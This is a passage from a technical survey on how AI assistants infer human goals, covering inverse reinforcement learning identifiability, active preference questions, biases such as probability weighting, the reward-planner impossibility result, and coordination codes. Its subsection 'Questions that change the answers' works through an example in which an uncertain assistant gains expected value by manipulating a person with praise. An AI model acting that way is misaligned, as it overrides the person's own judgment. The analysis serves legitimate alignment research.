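Each of these results begins with a response model and a list of goals, and the designer supplies both:

| Source | Possible goals | Prior | How the person chooses | Her rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A known set | Known to both players | She follows her half of the optimal pair | Perfect |
| Shafto and colleagues | A known set of concepts | Shared, and uniform in the experiments | She favors examples that lead the learner to the right concept | α positive, fixed at 1 |
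| Fisac and colleagues | A known set | Known to both, and she can also estimate the assistant's current belief | Boltzmann model applied to the team's expected reward | β positive and known |
| Malik and colleagues | A known set | Known, and uniform in the experiments | Any known function of her Q-values | Part of that function |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | A known set, with a separate signal for each goal | Known to both, with no goal at zero | Boltzmann model applied to the reward she expects with a literal assistant | β positive and close to infinite |

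A goal missing from the assistant's set of possible goals starts with zero probability, and updating by Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. If the principal wanted a third shape, the pragmatic assistant would still interpret her block as evidence for one of the two shapes it knew about.

As with an assistant that only watches, the designer sets the sign of β. Fisac and colleagues require it to be positive, as do Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Malik and colleagues' method could plan for a principal who reliably picked her worst option, but only if the designer supplied that policy, because the method has no step for inferring her policy from her behavior.

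## What can well-chosen questions reveal?

Instead of waiting for the principal to teach it, an assistant can choose the situations in which it watches her or the options it asks her to compare. Amin and Singh worked out how much an observer could learn if it could choose the situations freely. Unlike the assistants in the cooking games, which only had to pick one recipe from a short list, this observer starts without a list, and the person may attach any reward to each of d states. The observer does know her planner, and so knows that she acts optimally in every environment.

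### Binary search for a reward function

In each experiment, the observer chooses where each action leads from each state, or the probability that it leads to each of several states. It then sees the person's whole policy in that environment, which needs only two actions.

The observer first looks for her favorite state by arranging the states in pairs and letting her either stay in her current state or move to the other one in its pair. If she prefers s to s′, she stays in s and moves from s′ to s. One experiment therefore reveals her preference in every pair and eliminates half the candidates. The observer then pairs the remaining states and repeats the experiment. After about log₂ d experiments, only her favorite is left. A similar search finds the state she likes least.

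These two states set the scale, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. The observer makes both impossible for her to leave. In every other state s, it offers her a choice between staying in s for good and taking a gamble that sends her to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If she stays, s is worth at least p to her, and if she gambles, it is worth at most p. The observer starts with p = 1/2, and each answer halves the range of possible values for s. Because p can differ from state to state, the search can run for all the states at once. Decision theorists have long used this method, called the standard gamble, to measure how much people value things.

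Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the observer will accept for any state. The experiments recover the person's reward function up to scale and shift, provided that she prefers some states to others. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, finding the best state takes about 10 experiments, finding the worst takes another 10, and the gambles take 7.

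Each of those 27 experiments shows what the person would do in every state. An assistant that asked her about the same choices one at a time would need more than 8,000 questions. The experiments also require rearranging the world so that one step can lead from any state to any other, which no real assistant can do. Amin and Singh acknowledge this and then consider an observer that can choose only from a limited set of environments.

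### Choosing which maze to build

Every observation rules out the reward functions under which the person's behavior would not have been optimal. Those that remain form a region in the space of reward functions, and a good experiment removes a large part of it. The observer can't know in advance how much an experiment will remove, because that depends on what the person does. Amin and Singh therefore use a cautious greedy rule. The observer works out the least it could learn in each available environment, then picks the environment where this minimum is greatest.

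A greedy rule, which looks only one step ahead, can't do much worse here than a strategy that plans all its experiments together, because experiments have diminishing returns. An experiment never excludes more if it is run later than it would have excluded earlier. If the best possible strategy can guarantee removing a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the volume at the start.

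Amin and Singh tested an approximate version in simulated mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where the observer could only add or remove walls. One random square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the observer's largest error about any square. With only one maze, this error was above 5 even for the most favorable maze and the best settings of a standard method. After 25 mazes, it averaged 0.27 under the greedy rule and 0.97 under the better of two rules that drew mazes at random.

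An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the value of the lesser squares, so an observer that drew its mazes at random could still mistake a lesser square for an empty one. An observer with an error of 0.27 could tell the two apart. But the agent in these mazes never made a mistake, and the observer knew it never would.

### Two environments can be enough

If the person makes mistakes in a known way, the observer may need far fewer environments. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study a version of the Boltzmann model in which the person also gets a small bonus for keeping her choices varied. The observer knows β and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of each choice.

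In one environment, this is still not enough. Let π(a | s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the action leads to s′. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward functions that fit her policy are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. This is the general form of the credits and debits described earlier. Counting shows why the gap exists. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

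v(s) stands for everything the person expects from s onward, so the observer cannot tell apart what she likes about an action and what she likes about where it leads. Suppose she walks to work through the park. She may enjoy the park, or she may put up with it because the path leads to a bakery. If the bakery moves to another street and she still walks through the park, she probably enjoys it.

The theorem for two environments makes this exact. Each environment gives its own formula for R, with its own unknown v. Since R is the same in both, the observer can set the formulas equal, which gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine R up to an added constant. The observer could also use two people with the same reward function, provided that one discounts the future more steeply than the other and that actions lead to sufficiently varied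 places. For example, a person who cares little about the future would not cross a park she dislikes to reach a bakery, but a more patient person with the same reward function might.

Amin and Singh's observer needs more environments because error-free choices show only the order of the options, not how far apart they are. In the theorem for two environments, an observer that assumes the wrong β only rescales the rewards, as long as the true β is the same in both. If the person is more careful in one environment than in the other and the observer doesn't know it, the inferred rewards can be wrong in ways that rescaling can't correct, or the equations may have no solution. Cao and colleagues point out that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward function.

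### What no number of environments will show

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the environments differ enough, which a computer can run before anyone observes the person. The test counts how many of the equations are independent, a number called the rank. With two environments and n states, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what the person does.

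Most pairs of environments seem to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the maximum rank, 35. Two versions of a simulated grid of 100 squares also passed when steps went in a random direction 40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other. Two versions of the grid that differed only in the discount factor passed too.

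An observer cannot identify all of a person's goals when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what she does. She may love or hate sunny days, but because her choices don't affect how many there are, adding any reward for sunshine to her reward function leaves her policy unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of observed people is enough to determine whether they like sunshine, even if the weather follows a different pattern for each of them.

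Often this does no harm, because the assistant cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues found that, in a simulated grid with wind, observing more than four environments added no information, and the reward function remained ambiguous. A policy trained on the recovered reward function was still optimal under wind patterns the observer had never seen. The ambiguity would matter if the assistant gained some influence over what the person could not affect, for example by booking her holiday.

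An assumption about the form of the reward function can substitute for missing observations. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment, with 400 states, observing the firm in two environments gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The rank fell short because the firm's productivity varies independently of its decisions. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the observer could identify it exactly from the same behavior.

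Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow the noise model in these theorems. They extend their results to a broader family of noise models, but they say it is an open question whether any model in that family describes people well.

### A person whose preferences change with time

The theorems so far also assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with an example about a gym.

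A person can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. If she buys the membership, she can either go home or exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute person sticks to her plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership.

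The same reward function thus leads to three different kinds of behavior, and an observer that assumed the wrong kind would misread her. Skalse and Abate show that there is a problem even if the observer assumes the right one. Suppose it knows that she is naive, with Boltzmann errors, and knows both her discounting and her β. Two very different sets of rewards still fit everything she does at this gym:

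| | Buy a membership | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| She likes being a member | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

When the time comes to exercise, someone who likes being a member values it at −1.5 + 1/2 = −1, and so does someone who wants to be fit. At the start, the person who likes being a member plans to buy the membership and go home. She values this plan at 1, the same value that the person who wants to be fit places on her own plan to exercise. Their choice probabilities are therefore identical at every step. But an assistant that gives present and future rewards equal weight should get the person who wants to be fit to exercise, for a total of 13. Exercise would reduce the other person's total from 1 to 0.5.

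Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function, in nearly every environment where the task ends within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the assistant discounts the first step of delay exactly as the person does.

Their theorems concern behavior in a single environment, so another question may still help. The assistant could ask the person to sign up now for an exercise session that is ten steps ahead and that she can't cancel. At that distance, exercise and its benefits have nearly equal weights, 1/11 and 1/12. The session is worth −16/11 + 30/12 ≈ 1.05 to someone who wants to be fit and about −0.05 to someone who likes being a member, so their answers will differ over time. The assistant can find this question and interpret the answers only if it knows how she discounts.

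### Picking the most informative comparison

Most practical systems do not build environments for people to live in. They show a person two options, such as two routes or two answers from a chatbot, and ask which she prefers. The assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every answer. In active preference learning, it also chooses which comparison to ask about, usually the one with the highest expected information:

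expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is certain of the answer. The average covers the reward functions R that the assistant considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the assistant thinks the principal is equally likely to prefer pastry or fruit, and its response model assumes she chooses the one she prefers 88 percent of the time. If it asks her to choose between them, it can't predict the answer, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Even if it knew her preference, 0.53 bits of uncertainty would remain because she sometimes chooses the other. Her answer is therefore expected to provide 0.47 bits of information about her preference. A choice between two identical pastries would be equally hard to predict,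 but knowing her preference would not make it any easier, so her answer would provide no information about it. The best questions have answers that the assistant can't predict but that the person, knowing her goal, can give reliably. To find them, the assistant needs a response model before she has answered anything.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) combines this approach with choosing the environment. The system learns how a person weighs features of a delivery robot's route, such as the terrain it crosses. It samples several weightings that are still possible, plans the best route for each, and asks about the most informative pair of routes. It also alters an imaginary map, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to make the pair as informative as possible. With 10 simulated users, the system converged within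 15 questions, compared with about 25 for the next-best method. On new terrain maps, routes planned from its learned rewards fell an average of 0.7 percent short of the ideal, compared with 4.4 percent for the best older method. Neither sampling weightings nor altering the map beat that older method on its own.

Questions can be expensive even when the assistant chooses them well. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which a person has to try out before she can compare two settings. They assume that each trial takes two minutes. The assistant must learn both what a setting does to the user's body and how much she values the result. They simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes, and counted the comparisons needed before the assistant predicted 90 percent of new preferences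 correctly:

| How the assistant chose the next setting | Comparisons needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Highest expected information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Park and Collins devised a rule called boundary lookahead. The assistant takes a set of settings that, as far as it knows, the user may or may not prefer to her current one, and estimates how much each possible trial would reduce its uncertainty across the set. Under the plain information rule, the assistant often chose comparisons that looked informative but that it could not reliably bring about, because it did not yet know what the settings would do. With the largest number of outcomes tested, the plain information rule required more comparisons than random choice.

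The test set for the 90 percent target included many pairs with similar rewards. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with a moderate or large difference in reward, boundary lookahead needed about 50 comparisons. They also found that leaving out an outcome that users cared about sharply increased the error, whereas including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. For example, an assistant that never measures comfort cannot learn how much the user values it, however well it chooses its questions. They have not yet tried the method on real people.

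Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to focus on close comparisons. They want to learn which of two chatbot responses a person prefers, for every pair in a collection. For each pair, the assistant estimates the difference in reward, with a margin of error. If the whole margin lies on one side of zero, the preferred response is already clear, even if the strength of the preference is still uncertain. The next question should therefore be about a pair whose margin still includes zero. Their simplest rule picks the pair for which the margin of error most exceeds the estimated difference.

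The savings can be large. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a clear difference of 1 and the other is a near-tie with a difference of 0.1. A standard rule designed to reduce the error equally everywhere needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For another of their algorithms, the leading term in the number of questions is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the minimum for any reliable method. Both results assume that the person's answers follow the response model.

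### A precise wrong answer

Close calls are also where a small quirk in how someone decides is most likely to change her answer. The binary search over gambles depends entirely on close calls, because it narrows in on the exact point where she is indifferent.

One well-known quirk concerns probabilities. When people choose between gambles, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, represents this with a function w that turns each probability into the weight a person gives it. In the form that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992,

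w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ now describes the curvature of the function and has nothing to do with discounting. Their estimate for a typical person choosing between possible gains was γ = 0.61.

Suppose that pastry is the principal's favorite breakfast, with a reward of 1, and porridge is her least favorite, with a reward of 0. Fruit is worth 0.534 to her. The assistant offers her fruit for certain or a gamble that gives her pastry with probability p and otherwise porridge. It assumes that the gamble is worth p to her, but she treats it as worth w(p):

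| Chance of pastry | What the gamble is worth to her | Her choice | The assistant's range for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.421 | Fruit | 0.500 to 1 |
| 0.750 | 0.568 | Gamble | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 0.625 | 0.488 | Fruit | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 0.688 | 0.526 | Fruit | 0.688 to 0.750 |
| 0.719 | 0.546 | Gamble | 0.688 to 0.719 |

Her third answer excludes the true value, and no later answer can restore it. The search converges on 0.70, because w(0.70) ≈ 0.534. More questions make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Nothing in her answers looks wrong, because an optimal person who valued fruit at 0.70 would have given the same ones.

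The error also affects decisions that involve no chance. Suppose the assistant is planning five breakfasts, and their rewards add up. Three pastries and two porridges are worth 3 to her, and five servings of fruit are worth 2.67. The assistant values the fruit at 3.5, so it buys the fruit instead.

An assistant that knew how she weighs probabilities could have asked the same five questions and converted the result, since a person with this w who is indifferent at 0.70 must value fruit at about 0.53. Well-chosen questions can therefore remove the experimental ambiguity for an assistant that knows the planner, at least about anything her choices can affect. But her answers to these gambles fit both an optimal planner with a fruit value of 0.70 and a probability-weighting planner with a fruit value of about 0.53, and the binary search cannot distinguish between them.

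## Does the impossibility result still hold when the two sides interact?

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy concerns one person acting in an environment while an observer learns her policy. That environment can be almost anything, including a conversation in which an assistant asks her about probabilities it suspects she is misjudging, and she explains.

### Putting the conversation into the state

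Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person's actions depend only on the current state. They note in a footnote that this doesn't really restrict their setting, because the state can contain the whole history. They don't apply the footnote to dialogue. This report extends it to dialogue below with a short derivation, which adds to their paper only a choice of what the state contains.

Designers of assistants already make that choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which each state consists of the outside world and all messages so far. The designers fix a model of how the user responds, and the assistant uses it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each message.

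Let h be the history, meaning everything the two have said and done so far together with the current state of the world. The assistant's next move, u, may be a question or a physical action, and it follows some strategy σ(u | h). The principal then answers or acts with probability π(a | h, u). Her policy π now covers every possible conversation, including those that never take place. Planners and decompositions are defined as before, but with policies of this larger kind. The probability of a whole transcript is a product over its turns:

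P(transcript | p, R) = Π σ(u | h) × π(a | h, u) × T(h′ | h, u, a), where π = p(R)

T is the probability of what the world does next. The assistant cannot see p or R, so σ does not depend on them, and neither does T. That leaves π, which is the same for every decomposition of it. Any two compatible pairs therefore give each transcript the same probability, and by Bayes' rule

P(p, R | transcript) / P(p′, R′ | transcript) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

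The odds between the two pairs are the same after the conversation as before it.

Because σ can depend on h, the argument covers an assistant that chooses each question based on earlier answers. It also covers a teacher who adapts to the assistant she thinks she is dealing with, because whatever she has seen of it is already in h. If she also knows how the assistant was designed, the planner can take the design as a second input, so that p(R, σ) is her policy toward an assistant with strategy σ. For any reward function, some planner returns exactly her actual policy toward each σ, so trying out several designs on her does not help identify her goals either.

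The bound on regret also holds when the two sides interact. Let V(R, σ) be the total reward according to R when the assistant follows strategy σ, including any questions it asks. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same policy for the principal, so V(−R, σ) = −V(R, σ), and the earlier calculation works with whole strategies in place of single actions. An assistant that can ask anything before acting still cannot guarantee less than half the worst-case regret. If there is also a penalty for taking up the principal's time with questions, and the assistant knows its size, asking makes the guarantee worse because the penalty adds to the assistant's regret under both reward functions.

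Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant asks a question only when the expected improvement in its later actions outweighs the penalty for asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44 percent. Its questions are useful because the user model links each answer to some intents more than others. An assistant that gave every pair (p, R) the same prior probability as (−p, −R) would calculate that no question was worth asking.

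### What the answers do settle

Each answer is evidence against the decompositions that made it improbable, and with enough answers the assistant could learn the principal's whole policy. But the answers cannot distinguish between decompositions that produce that same policy. Suppose the principal who eats pastry on 88 mornings out of 100 says that she would rather have fruit. She may be answering honestly, or she may prefer pastry and be giving the answer that sounds healthier. For either goal, there is a planner that would produce both her answer and her eating habits.

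How much a question helps therefore depends on which planners the assistant considers plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house and decides to call. Bob can beat her only if he holds four tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

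One could ask Alice what she would do if she could see Bob's cards. If she knew that her hand was better, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted Bob to win. Her answer would show which goal she has, provided that she pursues it rationally and answers truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice people could tell what Alice wants from her behavior in other situations, but say that such judgments already contain many normative assumptions.

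### The truth-teller and the liar

In a well-known logic puzzle, a traveler has to get directions from someone who either always tells the truth or always lies. The traveler solves it by asking how the person would answer a direct question. To learn what someone wants for breakfast, the assistant can likewise ask, "Would you say yes if I asked whether you want pastry?" A liar who wants pastry would say no to the direct question, so she lies about that and says yes. The two lies cancel, so the answer is yes exactly when the person wants pastry, and the assistant learns her goal without learning whether she is a liar.

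A third type of person is honest but mistaken about what she wants. She believes she wants fruit when she really wants pastry, or the reverse. She answers every question sincerely, including questions about how she would answer other questions.

| Type | Real goal | "Do you want pastry?" | "Would you say yes if I asked whether you want pastry?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | Pastry | Yes | Yes |
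| Truth-teller | Fruit | No | No |
| Liar | Pastry | No | Yes |
| Liar | Fruit | Yes | No |
| Mistaken | Pastry | No | No |
| Mistaken | Fruit | Yes | Yes |

A mistaken person who wants fruit gives the same answers as a truth-teller who wants pastry. Asking either of them whether she might be mistaken does not help, because both sincerely say no. An arithmetic question would expose the liar, but the mistaken person answers it correctly. If the truth-teller's planner is p, the mistaken person's is −p, so this is a case of the original theorem's sign flip that might occur in practice.

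Suppose the assistant thinks that 80 percent of people are truth-tellers, 10 percent are liars and 10 percent are mistaken, and that the two goals are equally likely. If it asks the direct question and believes the answer, it will be right 80 percent of the time. The question about a question raises this to 90 percent by eliminating the errors that liars cause, and no further question can raise it higher. Liars are still identifiable, since nobody else gives their pattern of answers, but they stop being identifiable if the assistant also allows for people who are mistaken and lie about it.

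*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the original theorem in terms of entropy, as H(R, p) > H(π). The reward function R and planner p together contain more information than the policy π, because different pairs can produce the same policy. In the puzzle, suppose the assistant allows only for truth-tellers and liars, in equal numbers. Type and goal together amount to 2 bits, and so do the four equally likely patterns of answers, so the answers can determine both. If the assistant allows only for truth-tellers and mistaken people, type and goal still amount to 2 bits, but there are only two patterns of answers, which amount to 1 bit. No conversation can then determine both, because it can't supply more information about her than her policy contains.

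The clever question worked because the puzzle allowed only two types of people. Assistance games restrict the possible types in a similar way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the assistance game as a signaling game in which the principal's type consists of her tastes and degree of rationality. The paper assumes that the parameters of the game, including the set of possible types, are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on.

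### Does a shared reward exclude such people?

A defender of assistance games could object that the mistaken person would not behave like this in such a game. She and the assistant receive the same reward, so she would lower her own reward by steering the assistant toward fruit when she wants pastry. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the shared reward in a similar way to show that any pair of strategies that achieves the highest possible shared reward is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching strategies alone.

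The objection is correct about the game. A principal who always makes her best move, or who follows the Boltzmann model with a positive β, will not systematically mislead an assistant that understands her. But the rules of the game specify only what reward she receives. Deciding to look for an equilibrium, or writing down her response model, adds the assumption that she acts to get more of that reward, which fixes her planner before the first move. The mistaken person shares the assistant's reward as fully as anyone else, but after getting fruit, which is worth less to her than pastry, she asks for fruit again the next morning.

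The mistaken person may eventually notice that something is wrong and say so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find that asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct an action afterward. But a correction is another message, which the assistant interprets with the same user model. If she complains exactly when a truthful person with the opposite goal would, the assistant cannot tell the two apart by their complaints. If she complains at other times, the assistant still has to decide whether the complaint or the original request reflects her goal.

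This problem is unlikely to matter for most of what an assistant does. People usually know which recipe they want, and a designer who assumes so will rarely be wrong. The assumption is least reliable when people disagree about what someone wants, as with a smoker who says she wants to quit and asks for a cigarette. Conversation gives the assistant more evidence about such a person, but the assistant still needs a normative assumption to interpret it.

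### Questions that change the answers

Unlike a passive observer, an assistant that talks to a person may affect what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this problem in an appendix to their paper. In one of their examples, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

A person's policy includes what she does when someone manipulates her, so the planner and reward function have to account for that too. Suppose that the principal chooses fruit when left alone, but asks for pastry after the assistant has spent ten minutes praising it. Armstrong and Mindermann find three decompositions that fit a case like this:

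- She is rational throughout, and what she wants is fruit if left alone and pastry after the praise.
- She always wants fruit, and the praise has overridden her judgment.
- The praise has overridden her judgment, but by coincidence it makes her choose what she would want after the praise anyway.

They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her policy leads to high regret under her reward function. This matches the ordinary idea of manipulation fairly well, but an assistant can apply the definition only if it already knows her reward function.

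An assistant that is unsure may also have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose it gives the first explanation a probability of only 5 percent. Leaving her alone is worth 10 under every explanation. Praising some breakfast that is very easy to provide is worth 50 under the first explanation and 9 under the others. The expected value of the praise is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9 = 11.05, which is more than 10, so the assistant should praise the breakfast. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it very plausible that some reward function would be easy enough to satisfy for this to happen. An assistant that can choose what to say can thus raise the expected value by making the result very good under an unlikely explanation, which a passive observer cannot do.

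### Two codes for the same buttons

Even if the designer is right that the principal is perfectly rational and knows her goal, a second ambiguity remains. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the principal wants either a blue object or a red one, and can press a blue button or a red button. The natural code is to press the button that matches the object. But if she expects the assistant to respond to the blue button by fetching the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and the assistant should then fetch red. Both codes are equilibria, and both earn the maximum reward.

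If the principal uses one code and the assistant assumes the other, the assistant brings the wrong object every time. As with the mistaken person, the assistant cannot tell from her behavior what she wants. She would press the blue button if she wanted blue and used the matching code, or if she wanted red and used the crossed one. The code is part of her planner, so rationality and a shared reward do not fully determine her planner. With ten objects and ten buttons, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes.

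People often solve such problems by converging on the option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called these options focal points, and Fisac and colleagues expect that competent robots will have to take them into account. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the code in their block game as a focal point. It comes from the literal human, who plays at the side more often when she wants the squat shape, so a block there is some evidence of that shape even before anyone tries to signal.

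The block game also has a reverse code, in which a block on top means the squat shape and a block at the side means the L. An assistant that expects this code responds to each move with the opposite one. With Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's payoffs, a principal then earns 2 if she wants the L and 0 if she wants the squat shape, whichever move she makes. Neither she nor the assistant can do better by changing strategy alone, so the reverse code is also an equilibrium. The assistant learns her goal with certainty in every game, but it still builds the wrong thing when she wants the squat shape, because her signal has used up the block needed for that shape.

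The reverse code is worse than the usual one, so two players looking for the best equilibrium would avoid it. The players have no such guide with the buttons. Pressing a button does nothing by itself, so a literal human has no reason to press one rather than the other, and an assistant that expects a literal human learns nothing from the press. A pedagogic human who anticipates that assistant has no reason to prefer either button, so the reasoning that settled the block game can't begin here.

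The designer had also excluded some codes from the block game in advance. Two players could otherwise agree that placing the first block facing east means the squat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat placements that differ only in position or direction on the ground as the same action, so the first block can't signal anything.

### Avoiding arbitrary codes

AI systems that learn to cooperate by practicing with copies of themselves often develop arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies how to build agents that can cooperate with a partner they have never met. In its simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and receive 1, but they almost always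 fail when they meet agents from another training run. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

Their method, other-play, reaches that choice by training each agent with partners that see a randomly relabeled version of the game. If two levers are interchangeable, a strategy that depends on telling them apart will usually fail in training, so the agent learns to avoid it.

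Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained in the usual way scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with separately trained agents. In one case, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with separately trained agents to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable, that score rose to 22.07, and their scores with their training partners barely fell.

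The method also helped when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a conventionally trained agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the conventional one. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in three.

Other-play would not settle which code to use for the two buttons, however. If the designer treats the buttons as interchangeable, swapping their labels turns each code into the other. The agent then finds that no code works more than half the time, and it stops using the buttons to communicate. If the designer instead says that colors matter, so that a relabeling must swap blue and red on both the buttons and the objects, both codes stay the same, because the swap doesn't change whether a button's color matches its object's.

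*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) identifies this second problem in general form. Other-play can leave several equally good policies, and two agents may choose different ones, so the paper adds a tie-breaking rule that both agents apply. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the related point that removing arbitrary conventions does not determine what the agents should coordinate on instead. The paper gives them an additional signal based on what both are attending to.

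People match blue with blue because of what they have learned outside the game. Hu and colleagues observe that if designers could accurately predict what people would do, they could coordinate with them just by finding the best response to those predictions. A good enough response model would therefore include the code.

### Learning the code from rewards

If the two cannot agree on a code beforehand, they might develop one through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how quickly this can happen. In each of T rounds, the principal sees her current preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

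The principal's algorithm works out a good pair of policies for her and the assistant, follows her half, and rarely changes it. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her possible actions. When she presses the blue button, for example, it tries different objects and gradually learns which response earns reward. As long as her policy stays stable, this is enough for the assistant to learn the code. The assistant does not need to know what her preferences are, or even what preferences she might have.

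Up to logarithmic factors, the pair's total regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4). It grows only in proportion to T^(1/2) if the two start with a shared code, a table that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant. She can then announce a change of policy instead of leaving the assistant to discover it. To halve the average regret per round, they need 16 times as many rounds without the shared code and four times as many with it. The T^(1/2) rate is the best possible, but whether a pair without a shared code can achieve it is an open question.

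Both rates are relative to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. The difficulty arises when there are more goals than signals. If the principal has only ten signals, the assistant can use at most ten different responses, each of which may suit several of her goals. Choosing the ten that together suit the most goals is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63 percent of the optimum is NP-hard.

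The results also require that the principal's preferences do not depend on earlier rounds. If an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, and there are three goals but only two signals, regret is at least T/6 for any pair of algorithms. Real preferences respond to earlier experience, though seldom in the most damaging way.

The assistant sees the reward in this setup, and that matters most for identifiability. In the derivation for dialogue, the probability of what happens next, T(h′ | h, u, a), did not depend on the principal's goal, but an observed reward does. If the assistant brings fruit and sees a reward of 1, it can reject any reward function that gives fruit −1, no matter which planner is paired with it. The transcript now contains evidence about her goal that has not passed through her planner, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) no longer predict the same transcripts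 and the theorem does not apply.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an assistant without this advantage. A person repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value from the rewards she receives. The assistant sees her choices but not her rewards, so what it can learn depends on how her choices reflect them. A person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with help, because she may benefit more from a way of choosing that communicates her rewards clearly to the assistant.

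### Where the reward signal would come from

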